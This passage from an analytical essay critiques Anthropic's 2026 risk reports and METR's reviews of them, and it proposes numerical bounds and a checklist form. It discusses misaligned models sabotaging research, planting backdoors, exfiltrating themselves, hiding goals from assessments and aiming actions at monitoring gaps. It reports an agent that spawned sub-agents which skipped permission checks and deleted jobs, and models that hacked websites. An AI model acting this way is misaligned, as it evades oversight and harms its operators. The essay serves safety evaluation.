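The search would support an upper bound on misuse only if Anthropic also stated what share of the transcripts it had kept and how many harmful ones its search tool misses. The gap was an error that nobody had listed in February, and it understated the risk.

### The parts of the August argument

For misalignment, Anthropic starts from eight pathways to catastrophe. They include deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data, a model copying itself out of the company, and interference in government decisions. It then divides the risk along these pathways into three sources and treats the risk from each as a product:

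risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a wide range of inputs and "context-dependent" if it appears only under narrow conditions that testing could miss. The table lists what Anthropic says about each factor.

| Source of risk | Does it exist? | Harm if it does | Do safeguards stop the harm? |
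|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Yes, with observed examples | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | "Low" for this and the next factor combined | | "Likely" |

This improves on a single overall rating because a critic can say which entry is wrong. Mowshowitz, for example, rejects "somewhat likely" in the second row. He argues that if pervasive misalignment remains unknown, the company has failed to detect it, so its safeguards would probably fail too.

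However, multiplying verbal ratings doesn't give a usable bound, because readers can reasonably assign very different numbers to the same words. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean at most 5%, and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards stop at least 55% of the harm. The second row then contributes up to 5% × 45%, or 2.25%, of the harm that such misalignment would cause. If another reader takes the same words to mean at most 0.1% and at least 80%, the row contributes up to 0.1% × 20%, or 0.02%. The first figure is more than a hundred times the second.

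The entries also depend on the same claim, Anthropic's first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims would fail without it. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, if there is a 10% chance that the first claim is false, and a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment in that case (both figures are again invented), the probability of pervasive misalignment is at least 2%, however good the rest of the argument is.

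Anthropic states the direction of its main doubts. The report lists four limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness may be more common, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful. All four would make the true risk higher than the rating. Saying so is more candid than claiming that every error is conservative. But without estimates of how large these effects are, readers can't tell whether one step from "very low" to "low" covers all four.

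### Where there are numbers

The numbers in the August report are mostly about monitoring. Automated monitors check the work that models do inside Anthropic, with coverage ranging from all of some kinds of traffic to less than 1% of others. Staff read about 50 of the most worrying records each week.

These figures feed into the claim that safeguards are likely to stop harm. Anthropic's reasoning is that a misaligned model would have to try many times, that some attempts would fall where a monitor is looking, and that one detection would probably lead staff to the problem. If a monitor checks a share c of the relevant traffic and recognises a share d of the bad actions it checks, the chance of catching at least one of k independent attempts is

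1 − (1 − c × d)ᵏ

With c at 25% and d at 40%, the chance of catching a single attempt is 10%, and it takes 29 attempts for the chance of catching at least one to reach 95%. The argument is therefore good for harms that need many steps but poor for single-step harms. Anthropic similarly said in the 2025 pilot that its evidence about capabilities gave strong reassurance about long, careful schemes but less about one-off actions.

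Anthropic publishes estimates for c and has tested d, but there is no estimate of k. Mowshowitz notes that in two of the tests of d, a second filter, which cuts false alarms about 185-fold, also discarded most of the genuine problems. The formula also assumes that whether an attempt falls in monitored traffic is random. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what the monitors miss, and c would be zero for attempts aimed at those gaps.

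One incident shows how this can go wrong without any intent. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletions from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

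Some published counts would allow a bound. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. The rate is about one in 47,000, with a 95% upper bound of about one in 18,000 if the occasions were independent. But the bound covers only detected incidents, and Anthropic detected these in a review it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

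The section on automated research has a measurement and a limit to compare it with. In a test called CoBench, models try to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Calculating a confidence bound on the 62.8% would require the number of problems, and the 85% limit needs separate justification. Still, a later score of 86% would count against the claim that the model can't replace research staff more plainly than any result could count against a rating of "low".

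Anthropic's second numerical limit for research, which it treats as an early warning, is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company believed its models had not reached it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, partly disagreed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this limit.

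Outsiders can't settle that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. This is a reason to publish a range, which could have conveyed that uncertainty without revealing the confidential evidence.

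### A survey of staff

The clearest case of a rating that went beyond its evidence comes from six months earlier. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model.

METR reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and problematic framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. The overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

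METR's executive summary leaves out the survey's counts, so the ones here are assumed. Suppose 16 people answered and 11 chose the lowest option, a probability of "less than 50%". Anthropic then went back to the five who chose something higher. Four of them moved to the lowest option, and the fifth never gave a direct answer.

Manski's method shows what the final answers allow. Fifteen people hold a probability somewhere between 0% and 50%, and the sixteenth could hold any probability at all. The lowest possible average is 0%. The highest is

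(15 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 16 = 53%

An average of 1% and an average of 45% would both fit the data. An average of 1% might help support a "very low" rating, but 45% could not.

Most of this width comes from the form's coarse options, and little of it from the missing answer. If the sixteenth person had also chosen "less than 50%", the top of the range would have fallen only to 50%. The form could easily have offered more options. If the lowest had been "less than 5%" and the same 15 people had chosen it, the average would have been at most 11%, or at most 5% if the sixteenth person had chosen it too.

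The missing answer matters more when bounding the share of all staff who would choose one of the higher options. If we treat the 16 as a random sample of staff, no such answers out of 16 gives a 95% upper bound of 17%. If the missing answer counts as a high one, the bound is 26%.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because it went back only to people who had given high answers, which could only lower the average. Before it, five people were at 50% or above, so the average had to lie between 16% and 66%. Afterwards the range was 0% to 53%. The five may have misunderstood the question, in which case the new answers are better. But some of the other 11 might have misread it in the opposite way, and nobody asked them. A developer could avoid this problem by following up with everyone or with a random selection.

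Even a perfect survey would measure opinion, so to infer risk from it, Anthropic must assume that people who work with a model can judge whether it could automate research. They know the model's failures better than any outsider does, but they may judge it by how they happen to use it and so miss what it could do with better tools. METR's doubts about calibration apply to both overestimates and underestimates of the model's ability.

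METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said that it would likely have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but that more evidence had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the published argument for it was inadequate. A reader who checks only whether the rating was correct would miss that inadequacy, and the next report might rely on the same kind of survey for a more capable model. METR recommended a larger sample, finer options, different framing, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

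### Weeks without an incident

Similarly, in its review of the February sabotage report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

Anthropic's case against dangerous hidden goals combined three claims. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals, its alignment assessment found no sign of them, and Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic says that no single claim is enough. Bayes' rule shows how they work together:

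odds of hidden goals after the assessment = odds before × h

Here h is the chance that a model with such goals would pass, and the formula assumes that a model without them always passes. If the starting probability is 10% and h is 10%, the assessment lowers the probability to about 1%. If h is 50%, the probability stays above 5%. Most of the reassurance therefore depends on h, and this is where METR disagreed most. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Minor faults may be harder to notice than a dangerous goal, so these misses don't give a value for h, but they count against assuming a very small one.

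One of the few figures in Anthropic's argument about training comes from asking Claude Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power. None of the graded environments scored above 18, but the grader failed to run on a small minority. Those environments are like the crashed runs in the running example, because they could have received any score.

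METR also said that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The strength of that evidence depends on v, the chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident by then. A period without an incident is 1/(1 − v) times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. This ratio is only about 1.4 if v is 30%, and it reaches 10 when v is 90%.

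The value of v might well be high for a reckless model, but it would be close to zero for a patient one. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely in current models without earlier failures that would have revealed the danger. The estimate of v also depends on people noticing incidents, and no one noticed for eleven months that the biology filters were off.

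Timing also limits this evidence, because a developer can't use a period without incidents after release to justify the release. It can use that period to justify keeping the model available, or as evidence about a similar successor. A safety case that relies on such a period to justify the release has to be a case for a limited pilot.

METR's access has varied as well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's position in October as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

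### Other developers

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are organised around capability thresholds, which OpenAI calls "High" and "Critical" and Google DeepMind calls "critical capability levels". Both companies define these thresholds mainly in words, by what a model would enable someone to do. Neither framework converts a threshold into a probability of harm.

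Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. These thresholds are the margin of safety discussed earlier and have the same weaknesses. OpenAI has sometimes openly erred on the side of caution. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That is a clear and checkable way to decide on safeguards, but it doesn't show how much risk remains once they are in place.

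The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a broader complaint in a 2025 essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but Stein-Perlman argued that they usually failed to explain why the results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. He also accused companies of drawing out too little of their models' ability and of publishing too little for outsiders to judge how much they had missed.

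Anthropic's later reports partly address this by laying out the steps between evidence and conclusion. Kaur's audit, described earlier, points to the counts that readers still need to calculate a bound.

Outside assessments may make companies easier to compare. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating without authorisation. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers are much better placed to judge this report than the later assessment of research at Anthropic, where most of the key evidence was missing.

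### A form that a reviewer can check

Companies have a reason to rate risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic says that the probabilities of the possible effects of automated research are hard to assess and that its staff have no consensus on a specific figure. A range would show that disagreement, which a precise number would hide. If the range is really 0% to 50%, readers need to know that when deciding whether to trust the rating.

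A developer could attach a one-page form to each main claim. The form below extends the earlier table of errors to a whole claim, and is filled in for the staff survey using the working figures above.

| Item | Entry for the staff survey |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is "very low" |
| Limit, as a number | None stated |
| Target quantity | The probability that one of these models automates research in a key field and that this leads to catastrophe |
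| Quantity measured | Staff opinion about what the model can do |
| Counts | 16 people: 15 final answers of "less than 50%", one without a direct answer |
| Range the answers allow | An average between 0% and 53% |
| Sampling bound | Up to 26% of staff might choose a higher option, if the 16 are a random sample |
| Linking assumption | People who use the model can judge whether it could automate research |
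| Evidence for that assumption | None given; METR's earlier research on similar surveys counts against it |
| Errors that could understate the risk | Missing answer counted as negative (3 points at the top of the range); only high answers followed up (range was 16% to 66% before); partial automation left out (size unknown) |
| Errors that could overstate the risk | Staff may overrate a tool they use every day (size unknown) |
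| Tipping value | None without a limit; if the limit were an average of 10%, the range would already include values above it |
| Other evidence | METR's evaluations; no public report of the model automating a key field |
| Was it available before release? | The survey was; the other evidence came later |
| Outside check | METR, with some non-public material: accepts the conclusion but not the argument |
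| Cheapest improvement | Ask again with finer options, and follow up everyone |

A reviewer can check most of these entries in an afternoon, and can see without statistics that the survey alone doesn't support the claim. The form also separates whether the conclusion is true from whether this evidence shows it, a distinction METR had to draw itself.

In some entries, a developer might leave out an error or understate its size, and a reviewer without access to the original answers could not tell. Confidential evidence is less of an obstacle, since an outside evaluator could confirm the range and the counts without publishing the evidence. The missing limit in the second row is the easiest to supply, because Anthropic would only have to say what probability it means by "very low".
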